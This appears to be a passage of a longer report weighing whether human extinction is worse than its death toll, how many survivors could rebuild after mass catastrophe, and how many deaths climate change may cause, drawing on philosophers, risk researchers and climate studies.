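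One reply is that later centuries will be worth more because more people will live in them and live better. Thorstad also modeled this, assuming that each century's value grows with the square of its distance from now. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth only 4.5 present-day centuries if the risk is 20% per century, but 49,950 if it is 0.2%.

A better reply is that the danger is temporary. If the 20% risk lasts for two centuries and then falls to 0.01%, a 10% cut this century is worth 160 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts for twenty centuries, the same cut is worth only three. Thorstad compared a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with one who has that chance on every day of a year. The first has good reason to spend heavily on staying alive, while the second will almost certainly die even if they survive the weekend, and might do better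 to enjoy the time left.

Bostrom expected the danger to fall because a disaster on one planet could not kill people living on others, fewer dangerous technologies would be left to discover, and an advanced civilisation would foresee trouble better. Thorstad was not persuaded, because people who think the present risk is high usually blame powerful new technology, and more powerful technology is still to come. He thought hopes that humanity will become wiser lacked detail. He took more seriously an economic model in which richer societies spend more on safety, but the danger in that model comes from consumption, while most pessimists worry about dangers from technology.

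Thorstad left aside the argument that advanced AI could itself end the dangerous period by managing other risks. This is a significant gap for AI, because someone who sees the arrival of powerful AI as a single dangerous period can consistently expect a high chance of extinction this century and a low one afterwards. Even if Thorstad is right, extinction would still be worse than its death toll, though not by an enormous multiple. At a risk of 20% per century, humanity would still lose four expected centuries of life.

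### Whether the future would be good

A long future is worth having only if the lives in it are good on balance. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, noted that even Parfit was cautious about this late in life, writing that our descendants "might" make the future very good. Others are more pessimistic. The philosopher David Benatar has argued that it would be better if there were no more people, or any other conscious life. Todd May thinks human extinction might be desirable because people inflict so much torment on animals. Given that record, conscious computer minds may also fare badly if people ever create them and treat them as tools.

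These doubts could reduce Bostrom's total or make it negative. If the future would contain more suffering than happiness, multiplying by 10 million billion lives makes survival look terrible. But pessimists and optimists both need a forecast, and neither has evidence that extends anywhere near a billion years.

Pettigrew argued that doubt alone could reverse the argument's conclusion. He imagined a choice between donating to a fund that works for a long and happy future and donating to one that works for a painless end to humanity. The first fund would make a long happy future more likely, but it would also slightly raise the chance of a long miserable one, because some of its efforts would prolong humanity's future without making it happy. He supposed that for every three units of probability the fund adds to the long happy future, it adds two to a middling future and one to the miserable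 one. Anyone who simply averages the outcomes, weighted by probability, should support that fund, provided the misery is not too much worse than the happiness is good.

Pettigrew objected to simple averaging. He described a birdwatcher choosing between one reserve where she will certainly see 49 new species and another where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second offers 50 on average, but choosing the first seems reasonable. Someone who is risk-averse in this way gives extra weight to the worse outcomes. The long miserable future is the worst outcome, and with enough extra weight on it, the painless end becomes the better choice. Pettigrew thought that moral choices should reflect the attitudes to risk of everyone they affect, leaning towards the more cautious, which would make that result more likely.

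He expected many readers to find the conclusion troubling and examined ways to resist it. One reason to doubt it is that the philosopher Lara Buchak, whose theory of risk he used, drew a very different lesson from the theory in a 2019 lecture. She argued that if we must spend a sum on either reducing the chance of extinction or the health of people alive now, we should spend it on reducing the chance of extinction. Risk aversion alone therefore does not settle the matter, because the answer also depends on which outcomes are considered and on how likely and how bad the miserable future is.

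### Whether people who never exist lose anything

Someone with a person-affecting view can accept that the future would be long and happy and still deny that missing it would be a loss, because extinction would leave nobody to regret the lives that never began. Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, reached a similar position from contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. She accepted only two of the four reasons she considered for thinking extinction wrong, and both were harms to existing people, namely their suffering and death and their psychological trauma. She rejected the loss of unborn people and the loss of rational life and civilisation as reasons.

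Parfit had a powerful reply that also applies to climate change. A country's energy policy affects where people live, whom they meet and when they have children, so after a century or two, most of the people alive would not have existed under a different policy. A reckless policy that leaves these people with polluted but worthwhile lives makes none of them worse off, because they would otherwise never have existed, but it still seems wrong.

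A strict person-affecting view would therefore dismiss most of the harm that today's emissions do to people in the distant future, as well as the loss of future people to extinction, so it does not automatically favour climate change as the greater danger. Parfit showed that the strict view has this unwelcome consequence, but he admitted that he had not found a better theory, which he called "Theory X".

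The philosophers Jeff McMahan and Melinda Roberts disagree about a narrower version of the question. McMahan believes that extinction would be the worst of all practically possible outcomes, and tried to explain why. He used an example from Jonathan Glover in which everyone takes a pill that makes their own lives as good as possible but leaves them infertile. In Roberts's description of the case in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?* (2025), existing people might have a wellbeing of 10 with the pill and 8 without it, while many later people would have a wellbeing of 10 if they were born. The pill makes every living person better off, so if taking it is still worse, as McMahan thinks, the explanation must concern the people who will never live.

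Roberts accepted three steps in his explanation: possible people matter for their own sake, they matter whether or not they ever exist, and a happy life benefits the person who lives it. She argued that the conclusion needs a fourth step, that the loss of this benefit must count against an outcome in which the person never exists. Roberts thinks we can reasonably deny this and hold that a loss counts against an outcome only if the person who suffers it exists in that outcome.

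McMahan had also argued from consistency in the paper that Roberts was answering, and she took him to think that this argument already supplied the fourth step. Almost everyone agrees that creating a child who will have a miserable life is bad. If a possible child's misery is a reason not to create it, he argued, a possible child's happiness should be a reason to create it. Roberts answered that the miserable child exists and suffers in the outcome we call worse, whereas the happy child never exists in the outcome McMahan calls worse. She argued that parents must do well by the children they have, but have no duty to have children.

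This answer undercuts McMahan's explanation for his belief but does not show that the belief is false. Roberts claims only that her distinction is credible and that McMahan cannot simply assume it is false. Glover's example is unusual because nobody in it dies early. In extinction by war, pandemic or hostile AI, eight billion people would lose the rest of their lives, and on Roberts's view each loss would count in full. She would only have to deny that the absence of future generations makes extinction even worse.

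### Reasons for survival that do not count future lives

Extinction could be worse than the deaths it causes even if unborn people lose nothing. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler asked readers to imagine that they will live out their natural lives but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He thought that many would lose heart in their current pursuits. A cancer researcher, for example, would have little reason to keep working on treatments that may take decades. He expected much the same despair if people simply stopped having children. If he is right, the living already depend on there being people after them, so they would lose more than years of life to extinction. The despair itself would require warning, however, and a sudden catastrophe might give none.

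Lenman (2002), in *On becoming extinct*, gave a similarly personal reason. He argued that it does not matter from an impersonal viewpoint exactly when humanity disappears, since it will disappear eventually, but that people reasonably want successors who will think about them and their work, much as they want children.

Other philosophers value humanity itself. Fanciullo's *Why prevent human extinction?* describes Johann Frick's view that humanity is valuable for its own sake, like a great work of art or a natural wonder, and that this gives us a reason to prevent its extinction. Bostrom quoted Robert Adams, who saw the future of humanity as a vast shared project to which we owe some loyalty. Hear This Idea's *S. J. Beard on Parfit, Climate Change, and Existential Risk* adds that we owe a debt to earlier generations, who worked trusting that later ones would benefit.

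These reasons do not depend on the dispute about unborn people, and they explain why losing the last 1% of humanity could be worse than losing any other 1%. But they do not produce numbers like Bostrom's. If humanity is valuable in the way that a great painting is, the reason to preserve it does not become a million times stronger because the future could be a million times longer. Someone who relies on Frick or Scheffler must judge how much worse extinction would be than its death toll alone, and careful people could reach very different answers.

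### The case from the living alone

The dispute about future people may matter less for policy than it seems. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argued that governments should spend far more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations do not matter. They considered nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI, and defined a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, a much higher threshold than most researchers use.

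They took most of their probabilities from the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the risk over the next century at 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. Treating the three as independent, they calculated the risk of at least one such catastrophe:

1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) ≈ 17% per century, or about 1.85% per decade

A catastrophe that killed five billion people in the next decade would kill at least five-ninths of the world's population. If everyone faces the same danger, each person has a 1.03% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years. Some Americans will die of other causes first, so Shulman and Thornley put an American's risk at about 1%, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

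Governments already put a price on small reductions in the risk of death when they decide whether a safer road is worth building. US agencies value each death prevented at more than $10 million. A programme that lowered the average American's risk by a tenth of a percentage point would prevent 330,000 expected deaths in a population of 330 million. That would be worth over $3 trillion, without placing any value on people not yet born.

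Shulman and Thornley thought this argument was also safer than Bostrom's, which they believed would justify too much. A government that gave full weight to 10 million billion future lives would have to ask its citizens for extreme sacrifices to achieve a minuscule reduction in risk, and voters would rightly refuse. Shulman and Thornley thought ordinary cost-benefit analysis would lower existential risk almost as much as a policy built around future generations. The main difference would be in projects that do little for people alive today, such as refuges to help civilisation recover, and governments could fund those to the extent that voters wanted them.

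The case depends on the probabilities, and Shulman and Thornley called the AI estimates the most speculative. Their 10% for AI comes from Ord, who was estimating existential catastrophe, which includes permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. If people lost control of the future but mostly survived, the outcome might fit Ord's definition without killing five billion people, so counting the whole 10% as mass death may overstate the danger to the living. Shulman and Thornley may also understate the danger from pandemics, because they made no allowance for ones that would kill billions without permanently ruining humanity's prospects. They left out climate change because they chose dangers they thought particularly cost-effective to reduce, so its absence does not mean they ranked it below the others.

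### When billions of deaths score nothing

A measure that looks only at the chance of extinction has an obvious fault of its own. Compare the certain death of half of humanity, followed by a full recovery, with a one in a million chance that everyone dies:

| | Expected deaths | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Half of humanity certainly dies | 4 billion | 0% |
| One in a million chance that everyone dies | 8,000 | 0.0001% |

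Ranking by chance of extinction puts a tiny risk of extinction above four billion certain deaths. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp have criticised the study of existential risk for relying on contested ideas about humanity's technological future. Émile Torres has argued that people who think this way can come to see enormous disasters, including severe climate change, as minor so long as humanity eventually recovers. Such critics can point to Bostrom's observation that the two world wars and the 1918 influenza scarcely show on a graph of world population, although he made it to convey how much worse losing the whole future would be.

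The usual reply is that a score can include both the deaths and the lost future, so nobody has to use the chance of extinction alone. Parfit said that the war killing 99% was worse than peace, and his claim about the last 1% does not imply that the other deaths don't matter. Bostrom called his rule of avoiding existential catastrophe "at best" a rule of thumb and accepted that there are other moral ends.

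However, including the deaths makes little difference if the lost future is large enough. Eight billion deaths are less than a millionth of Bostrom's 10 million billion future lives, so critics could fairly call including them a token gesture. Bostrom himself wrote that one might argue that the tiniest reduction in existential risk is worth more than saving a billion lives for certain. He added that saving a billion people would almost certainly matter more through its indirect effect on existential risk, whether good or bad, than through the lives themselves.

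The reply is much stronger for people who give the lost future a moderate weight, perhaps because they share Thorstad's doubts about how long that future would be or value humanity in Frick's way. They can consider extinction much worse than its death toll alone and still hold that a remote chance of it does not outweigh four billion deaths.

Bostrom ranked dangers by their chance of causing existential catastrophe, which includes a collapse that humanity never reverses. On that measure, the score of a war that killed 99% of people would depend on how likely the 80 million survivors were to recover, and it would be zero only if recovery were certain.

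## From mass death to extinction

About 8.3 billion people are alive today, so a catastrophe that killed 99% of them would leave 83 million, roughly the population of Germany. The table shows how many people would survive at five death tolls.

| Share killed | Survivors | A population of similar size |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 415 million | The world in the fifteenth century |
| 99% | 83 million | The world in about 2500 BC |
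| 99.99% | 830,000 | San Francisco today |
| 99.9999% | 8,300 | The first humans, by some estimates |
| 99.99994% | 5,000 | A small town |

One forecasting series defines near-extinction as the loss of 95% of people, and some surveys count fewer than 5,000 survivors as extinction. The share killed differs by less than five percentage points, but a 95% loss would leave about 415 million people alive, 83,000 times as many as 5,000. Even a very high death toll is therefore weak evidence that everyone would die.

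### How few people could start again

Conservation biologists define a "minimum viable population" as the smallest isolated group with a high chance, usually above 90%, of lasting for many generations. *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (Baum, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) cites estimates for humans ranging from 150 to 40,000. Some biologists reject any fixed number.

The low estimates have some historical support, because bands of about 70 people may have founded the populations of the Americas and Polynesia. In *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* (2007), the economist Robin Hanson assumed that humanity would need 100 survivors living close together. Luisa Rodriguez, who studied whether the survivors of a collapse would die out within a generation, put the minimum at 100 to 1,000 but added that a smaller group might survive. Some ten million Ashkenazi Jews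 descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago, although they have higher rates of several genetic diseases.

If 99.9995% of humanity died, 40,000 people would remain, enough to meet even the highest estimate of the minimum. But survivors count towards the minimum only if they can reach one another. Five thousand people split into groups of fifty on a hundred separate islands might all die out, while 500 people together on one fertile island might survive. Even a group with enough genetic variety could die out from disease, a storm or conflict among its members.

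### Three stages on the way to extinction

In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg divided the path to extinction into three stages. A catastrophe must start despite efforts to prevent it, and then grow to a global scale despite efforts to contain it. Finally, it must either kill the last survivors or leave them unable to last. The chance of extinction is the product of three probabilities:

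*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*

Here *c* is the chance that the catastrophe starts, *g* is the chance that it becomes global if it starts, and *e* is the chance that it ends in extinction if it becomes global.

One of their examples is a terrorist group that releases an engineered virus. They gave no probabilities for it, but suppose there is a 20% chance this century that such an attack causes a catastrophe, a 10% chance that the outbreak then becomes global, and a 1% chance that a global outbreak ends in extinction:

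0.20 × 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.0002, or 0.02%

Now suppose a second hazard has only a 2% chance of starting, but a 50% chance of getting through each later stage. It has a 1% chance of becoming a global catastrophe, half that of the virus, and a 0.5% chance of causing extinction, 25 times that of the virus.

Most evidence about mass death concerns *c* and *g*. To estimate *e*, researchers have to ask how a hazard could defeat people who live far apart, some of them with years of stored food. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues described five ways:

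- A ubiquity risk is present everywhere that people could live, such as a deadly toxin throughout the atmosphere.
- A vector risk travels with people, as a virus does. It would still have to reach disaster shelters, submarine crews and isolated peoples.
- An agency risk comes from someone or something that deliberately tries to reach everybody.
- A habitat risk leaves survivors in an environment that cannot support them, for example because dust from an asteroid impact stops crops from growing for many years.
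- A capability risk takes away something that survivors will need later, such as the technology to avert the next disaster.

Two nuclear wars with the same death toll could therefore have different values of *e*. One might cause a nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and the survivors starve. The other might leave survivors who can farm but never rebuild, so a later disaster kills them.

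### Extrapolating from past disasters

Hanson tried to estimate the chance of extinction from the sizes of past disasters. For many kinds of disaster, larger events become rarer according to a rule called a power law:

chance that deaths exceed *s* = *k* ÷ *s*ᵅ

The constant *k* reflects how common the disasters are, and the power α reflects how quickly the large ones become rare. Hanson used a power of 1.4 for deaths in terrorist attacks, so attacks that kill at least ten times as many people are 4% as frequent. For wars he used 0.41, so wars that kill at least ten times as many people are 39% as frequent. When the power is below 1, frequency falls more slowly than deaths rise, so the largest events cause most of the expected deaths.

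A power law has no upper limit, but a death toll cannot exceed the population. Hanson therefore needed an assumption about what happens near that limit, and he tried two. In the first, deaths equal the severity of the disaster until nobody is left. In the second, people differ in how well they can withstand a disaster, so that a few survive even very severe ones:

1 ÷ *D* = 1 ÷ *S* + 1 ÷ *T*

*D* is the number of deaths, *S* is the severity and *T* is the total population. A disaster with a severity equal to the population kills everyone under the first assumption but only half under the second. Killing 99% under the second assumption would take a severity of 99 times the population.

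Using his figures for war, Hanson calculated about a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction per year under the first assumption. Under the second, the chance that fewer than 100 people survive is about 1 in 500,000 per year. Both calculations use the same historical data, so the 500-fold difference comes entirely from a guess about events that have never happened.

Hanson called his analysis very crude and acknowledged that his data included no event that killed most of humanity. According to the video makers A Happier World, no known collapse has killed more than 20% of the world's people. Other curves may fit the same records about as well as a power law but give different odds for the largest events.

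The record of past disasters also cannot include causes that did not yet exist. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, which ranks past causes of population loss by the share of humanity killed, treats engineered pathogens and AI as new kinds of self-replicator. A record of wars and earthquakes is therefore poor evidence about the risk from either.

Humanity's long survival can be used to estimate the risk of extinction from natural hazards. If a constant danger has not struck in *n* years, one estimate of its yearly probability is 1 ÷ 3*n*. For the roughly 200,000 years our species has existed, that is about two in a million per year. *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks* (Baum, 2022) accepted this as a rough guide to extinction from natural hazards but argued that it is a poor guide to the collapse of modern civilisation. A solar storm that could now disable power grids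 would have done almost no harm to hunter-gatherers. The estimate is also somewhat too low, because if a natural disaster had wiped out humanity, nobody would be here to count the years.

### Why many survivors would probably live

Rodriguez imagined three catastrophes in a world of eight billion people and asked how the survivors would find food, water and one another, rather than extrapolating from past death tolls. The table gives her judgement of how likely each catastrophe is to lead fairly directly to extinction, within about a generation.

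| Share killed at first | Other damage | Survivors at first | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | None to infrastructure or climate | 4 billion | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | Ruined infrastructure and a nuclear winter | 800 million | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | The same, from a war with nuclear and biological weapons | 800,000 | Fairly unlikely |

She thought that extinction would become more likely than not only when somewhere between 99.999% and 99.9999% of people had died.

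Food is the most urgent problem in all three cases. If billions of people survived but farming and trade stopped, stored food would last only several months to a year, and Rodriguez expected many to die in the fighting over it. A smaller number of survivors could live on the remaining food for years while they learned to farm or fish. Between one and two billion people already live by subsistence farming, and she thought at least some of them could keep farming.

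Cooling after a nuclear war would also be uneven. Models of a war between the United States and Russia predict cooling of 10–30°C in the Northern Hemisphere but only 5–10°C in the Southern Hemisphere, so farming might continue in places such as Australia and New Zealand. The cold would last at most ten years.

Skills might be a greater problem than supplies. More than a hundred men of the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic because they did not know how to hunt there, while the local Inuit lived well. Rodriguez replied that today's survivors would have books, and she found that a popular survival manual contained most of the knowledge such explorers had lacked. However, reading how to make a fire or hunt a seal is much easier than doing it.

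Her main argument is that many separate groups would all have to fail. Suppose that 800,000 survivors form 80 groups of 10,000, and that each group has a 90% chance of dying out independently of the others:

0.90⁸⁰ ≈ 0.0002, or about 1 in 5,000

Even with a 99% chance of failure for each group, at least one would survive more often than not, since 0.99⁸⁰ is about 45%.

This calculation depends heavily on each group's chance of survival being independent of the others', as Rodriguez acknowledged. If there were a 5% chance that crops would fail everywhere for longer than any group could survive, the chance of extinction would be at least 5% however many groups there were. She also called her work a first step. She spent only a few hours on some of the questions and relied partly on interviews and popular books.

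Hanson was more pessimistic about what follows a disaster. A modern society needs electricity, water, transport and medicine, and if one fails for long, the others can fail too. People also cooperate partly because they expect to need one another's trust later, so they have less reason to cooperate when they may not live through the month. In his illustration, only one in fifty survivors of an extreme disaster also survives the social collapse that follows.

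Sociologists have found that people usually help one another after floods and earthquakes, which counts against such pessimism. But Rodriguez pointed out that victims of those disasters can expect outside help, while survivors of a worldwide collapse could not.

### Whether they would rebuild

In *What We Owe the Future*, the philosopher William MacAskill argued that humanity would probably recover even from the loss of 99% of its people. According to A Happier World's summary of his chapter, the survivors would have a great advantage over the people of 2500 BC because they would inherit tools, buildings and libraries, and would probably include some engineers and chemists.

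Societies have recovered from mass death before. The Black Death killed between a quarter and half of all Europeans in the fourteenth century, and Europe's population recovered within two centuries. The atomic bomb killed about 140,000 people in Hiroshima and damaged or destroyed 90% of its buildings, but the city regained its population within a decade. However, Hiroshima had the rest of Japan to help it, and the Black Death left fields and workshops intact. Rome took much longer to regain its peak population, about 1,400 years.

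In an unfinished draft from 2019 and 2020, Rodriguez put the chance that survivors would regain today's technology at 97% to 99.99%. Her more optimistic guess was that this would take 100 to 3,700 years, and her pessimistic guess was 1,000 to 33,000 years. She assumed that only natural disasters would threaten the survivors in the meantime, with a 1 in 870,000 chance of extinction per year.

That assumption explains much of the optimism. If recovery took 3,700 years and the survivors had a 1% chance of dying out each century, their chance of lasting until recovery would be only 69%. When Rodriguez released the draft, she warned that parts of it were probably wrong. She also said she had become more worried about permanent stagnation, mainly because extreme warming could make farming difficult for a very long time.

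Baum and colleagues were fairly confident that survivors would return to farming, which people have invented independently in several places. They were much less sure about industry, which developed only once, in Britain, and then spread. China, India, Greece and Rome all had learned societies and large trading networks without industrialising. Baum and colleagues tentatively judged that industry, once lost, would be about as likely to return as not.

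Survivors would also have less fuel, because earlier generations have already burned the coal and oil easiest to reach. MacAskill thought that a population of 80 million would struggle to industrialise without accessible coal. Rivers could supply power instead, and ruined cities would contain plenty of refined metal. Baum and colleagues still expected later civilisations to be smaller than ours, mainly for lack of fossil fuels, but said nobody could be confident about this.

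A second disaster could strike before the survivors had recovered from the first. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues compared this to the deadliest accident in aviation, when two planes collided on a runway. An attack at another airport had diverted traffic there, and because of the congestion, controllers could not keep taxiing planes clear of planes taking off. Neither the attack nor the congestion by itself would have killed those passengers.

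Civilisation might also recover and then collapse again, so *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe* criticises the usual focus on a single recovery. If civilisation had a 90% chance of recovering from each collapse, it would have only a 59% chance of recovering from five in a row.

### Lasting harm without extinction

In his chapter on recovery in *How Worlds Collapse*, Haydn Belfield concluded that a collapse would be unlikely to lead to extinction or to be permanent, although he could not rule out either. He was more concerned about which political and ethical systems would dominate the recovered world. People could regain electricity and medicine under governments much worse than today's, and those governments might last.

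The European conquest of the Americas shows that a population can survive enormous losses without regaining the future it would otherwise have had. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that epidemics brought by colonists killed 90% of the indigenous population. The survivors' descendants are alive today, but other people's governments control most of the land.

Catastrophes short of extinction may therefore matter for the distant future as well as for the people they kill. The philosopher Nick Beckstead argued in 2013 for judging actions by their effect on the whole course of civilisation, and suggested that preventing lasting catastrophes might be the best way to improve that course. Parfit's comparison between killing 99% and 100% of humanity covers only part of this concern, because the survivors of one catastrophe might have a much worse future than the survivors of another.

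To include such harm, Baum proposed dividing the loss of expected long-term value from a catastrophe by the loss from extinction. A result near zero means the catastrophe would hardly affect the long-term future, and a result of one means it would be as bad as extinction.

Suppose one collapse in ten would be permanent and as bad as extinction, while the other nine would end in full recovery. Collapse then has a weight of 0.1. If there is a 3% chance of collapse this century and a 0.2% chance of immediate extinction, collapse contributes 3% × 0.1, or 0.3%, to the expected loss, which is more than immediate extinction contributes. If only one collapse in a hundred were permanent, its contribution would fall to 0.03%.

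Researchers disagree about how likely humanity is to recover from a collapse, and there is little evidence to settle the question. Bostrom expected most collapses to end in recovery, whereas Baum and his colleagues were less hopeful. Estimating a catastrophe's death toll does not resolve the dispute, because recovery also depends on fuel, climate and politics.

### Hazards that stop and hazards that continue

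Some hazards do most of their damage and then stop. An asteroid strikes once, and its dust eventually settles. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that newer evidence suggests the violent eruption of Indonesia's Toba volcano about 74,000 years ago did not nearly wipe out humanity, contrary to what scientists once thought. He also considers nuclear war unlikely to cause extinction directly, although it would leave people much less able to deal with other threats.

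A natural pandemic can spread for years, but it needs people to carry it. As deaths and fear reduce travel, isolated groups become harder to infect. ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible account of how a natural pandemic could be the main cause of extinction, since the disease would have to reach nearly everyone and kill or sterilise almost all of them.

Other hazards could keep reaching survivors. Suppose that two catastrophes each kill 99% of humanity in the first year, leaving 83 million people. The first then ends. The second continues to kill 99% of the remaining people each year:

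- After two years: 830,000 survivors
- After three years: 8,300
- After four years: 83

The two catastrophes kill the same number of people in the first year, but only the second goes on to reduce humanity below even the lowest estimate of a viable population. Distance protects survivors from a hazard that has run its course, but much less from an attacker, human or machine, that can search for them and anticipate their plans. The fates of separate groups would then no longer be independent, so Rodriguez's reassuring calculation, which multiplies their separate probabilities, would not apply.

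Survivors of gradual environmental change would have no pursuer to evade, but the change may last more than a decade, whereas a nuclear winter would end within one. Baum and colleagues observed that slow catastrophes such as warming give people more time to adapt, but the conditions they must adapt to could last much longer.

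## Climate change on both measures

The number of people climate change kills will depend on how much the world warms and how well people cope. Scientists have made more progress on the first question than the second.

### How hot the world could get

If governments keep their present policies, the world will probably be 2.7°C to 2.9°C warmer in 2100 than before industrialisation. The UN Environment Programme estimated 2.8°C in October 2026, or 2.6°C if governments keep their pledges, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026). A month later, Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) estimated 2.7°C under current policies. The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather, in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (2026), calculated 2.9°C for a scenario in which policies stay as they were in 2025.

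Estimates from the year before were similar. Skeptical Science's *Exploring newly released estimates of current policy warming* (2025) lists seven central estimates from six studies, ranging from 2.4°C to 2.9°C. Some of the spread arises because the figures measure different things. Climate Action Tracker publishes medians, which warming has an even chance of exceeding, whereas UNEP's headline figure is one that warming has about a two in three chance of staying below. That is why UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) gave 2.8°C while Skeptical Science listed UNEP's central estimate as 2.6°C.

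The hottest outcomes matter most for extinction. Warming could exceed the central estimates if people emit more greenhouse gases than expected, if the climate is more sensitive to them, or if forests, soils and oceans absorb less carbon dioxide. Hausfather ran two new scenarios and the old worst case through the same simple climate model.

| Scenario | Central estimate for 2100 | Range (5% to 95%) |
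|---|---|---|
| Medium: policies stay as in 2025 | 2.9°C | 2.2–3.9°C |
| High: governments undo existing policies | 3.3°C | 2.6–4.4°C |
| Old worst case | 4.6°C | 3.5–6.2°C |

*On the death of RCP8.5* (Hausfather, Peters and Forster, 2026) puts the chance of at least 4°C of warming by 2100 at about 2%, using an earlier version of the medium scenario. The old worst-case scenario, RCP8.5 (later SSP5-8.5), assumed a fivefold rise in coal use. Modellers dropped it from their new set of scenarios because cheap solar and wind power and new climate policies had made it implausible. Many older estimates of deaths relied on it, so they assume a hotter century than researchers now expect.

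Warming will not stop in 2100, however. In the medium scenario, Hausfather found a one in four chance of passing 4°C by 2150. E&E News' *the worst case climate scenario is gone* reports that the new high scenario reaches roughly 5°C by 2150, a level the old worst case reached by 2100. Hausfather and colleagues noted that scientists now expect more harm from any given amount of warming than they once did, which offsets some of the good news about emissions.

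Researchers disagree more about the chance of 6°C of warming. The *Summary of John Halstead's Book-Length Report on Existential Risks From Climate Change* gives Halstead's estimate as "likely well below 1%" by 2100 on current policies. In *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction*, Kemp (2023) cited an older estimate of about 10% if carbon dioxide reaches 700 parts per million, but noted that newer research would lower it slightly. The two figures assume different emissions, so they conflict less than they seem to.

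### Deaths from heat, hunger, disease and war

Climate Action Tracker lists more than 50,000 deaths in Europe in the summer of 2026 among the recent effects of climate change. Those deaths amount to about six in every million people worldwide. Projections of future deaths differ far more than projections of temperature, mainly because researchers count different causes of death over different periods.

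The Spectator writer's figure of 250,000 extra deaths a year matches a 2014 estimate by the World Health Organization. The WHO modelled four causes of death for 2030 to 2050: childhood undernutrition (95,000 deaths a year), malaria (60,000), diarrhoea (48,000) and heat among older people (38,000). The total is a partial count because it leaves out war and economic collapse, and it assumes fairly favourable conditions in which countries keep getting richer.

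Climate change can kill by worsening people's diets, even without famine. Marco Springmann and colleagues (2016) combined a model of world farming with data on diet and disease, and estimated that worse diets due to climate change would cause 529,000 extra deaths in 2050. Most of these deaths came from people eating less fruit and vegetables than they otherwise would have, which leads to more heart disease, strokes and cancer. Fewer came from people being underweight. The model assumed that markets would keep working, so the estimate does not cover a year in which several exporting countries lose their harvests and ban exports.

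Deaths in war are even harder to project. Marshall Burke and colleagues (2009) compared temperatures with civil wars in sub-Saharan Africa between 1981 and 2002 and found more wars in hotter years. If that pattern held and wars stayed as deadly as they had been, warming would cause 393,000 additional battle deaths by 2030. The political scientist Halvard Buhaug replied in 2010 that the pattern disappeared under other reasonable definitions of civil war. Battle deaths also exclude deaths from hunger and disease caused by war, which are often more numerous.

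Researchers have much better records for deaths from temperature alone. Tamma Carleton and colleagues (2022) used data from 40 countries and found that both very cold and very hot days raise death rates, but less where people are richer or used to the climate. In the old worst-case scenario, they projected a net 73 extra deaths per 100,000 people in 2100, after subtracting the deaths from cold that warming would prevent. With ten billion people alive, that would be about seven million extra deaths that year, mostly in places that are already hot and poor.

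### Deaths per tonne of carbon

In *The mortality cost of carbon* (2021), Daniel Bressler added deaths from heat and cold to a standard model of the climate and the economy. He calculated that every 4,434 tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020, about what three and a half Americans emit in their lifetimes, would cause one extra death by 2100. He also estimated that in a world heading for 4.1°C, warming would kill 83 million people between 2020 and 2100. But results varied so much across the studies he used that his low estimate was negative, meaning that warming would save more people from cold than it would kill through heat.

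Joshua Pearce and Richard Parncutt (2023) instead used the rule of thumb that burning 1,000 tonnes of carbon kills one person. Burning a trillion tonnes would warm the world by about 2°C, so they expected that much warming to kill a billion people over roughly a century. The rule is an order-of-magnitude estimate that they chose after reviewing other research, and they did not model how each person would die. The true figure could be several times higher or lower.

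The two rates look similar, since 1,000 tonnes of carbon makes about 3,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The totals differ greatly, partly because Bressler counted deaths only up to 2100. In his calculation, a tonne emitted in 2080 has only twenty years to cause a death, so his rate for 2020 cannot simply be multiplied by all the carbon people will burn this century.

The largest figure comes from Catherine Richards and colleagues (2023), who estimated that about six billion people would starve by 2100 if the world warmed by 8–12°C or more. This is probably too high because they held the area of cropland constant, whereas farmers whose fields failed would try to plant elsewhere, including in northern regions that are now too cold. New farmland would not save everyone, because northern soils are often poor and hungry people may not be able to pay for food or cross a border to reach it.

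| Study | Causes counted | Warming or emissions | Period | Extra deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Health Organization | Undernutrition, malaria, diarrhoea, heat | Medium to high emissions | 2030–2050 | 250,000 a year |
| Springmann and colleagues | Poorer diets and low weight | About 2°C above the late twentieth century | 2050 only | 529,000 |
| Burke and colleagues | Battle deaths in sub-Saharan Africa | About 1°C above the late twentieth century | To 2030 | 393,000 |
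| Carleton and colleagues | Heat and cold | Old worst case | 2100 only | About 7 million |
| Bressler | Heat and cold | 4.1°C by 2100 | 2020–2100 | 83 million |
| Pearce and Parncutt | All causes | 2°C | About a century | 1 billion |
| Richards and colleagues | Starvation | 8–12°C or more | To 2100 | About 6 billion |

Bressler's estimated death toll is about 1% of the eight billion people alive today, and Pearce and Parncutt's is 12.5%. Only Pearce and Parncutt's would pass the common 10% threshold for a global catastrophe, but the deaths would be spread over too many years to meet definitions that require them to occur within five.

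Bressler's estimate is too high in one respect, because it assumes more warming by 2100 than people now expect, but it also undercounts deaths by omitting hunger, disease and war. A death toll of tens of millions to a few hundred million this century seems reasonable given the evidence, though this range is a judgement because nobody has modelled all the causes together.

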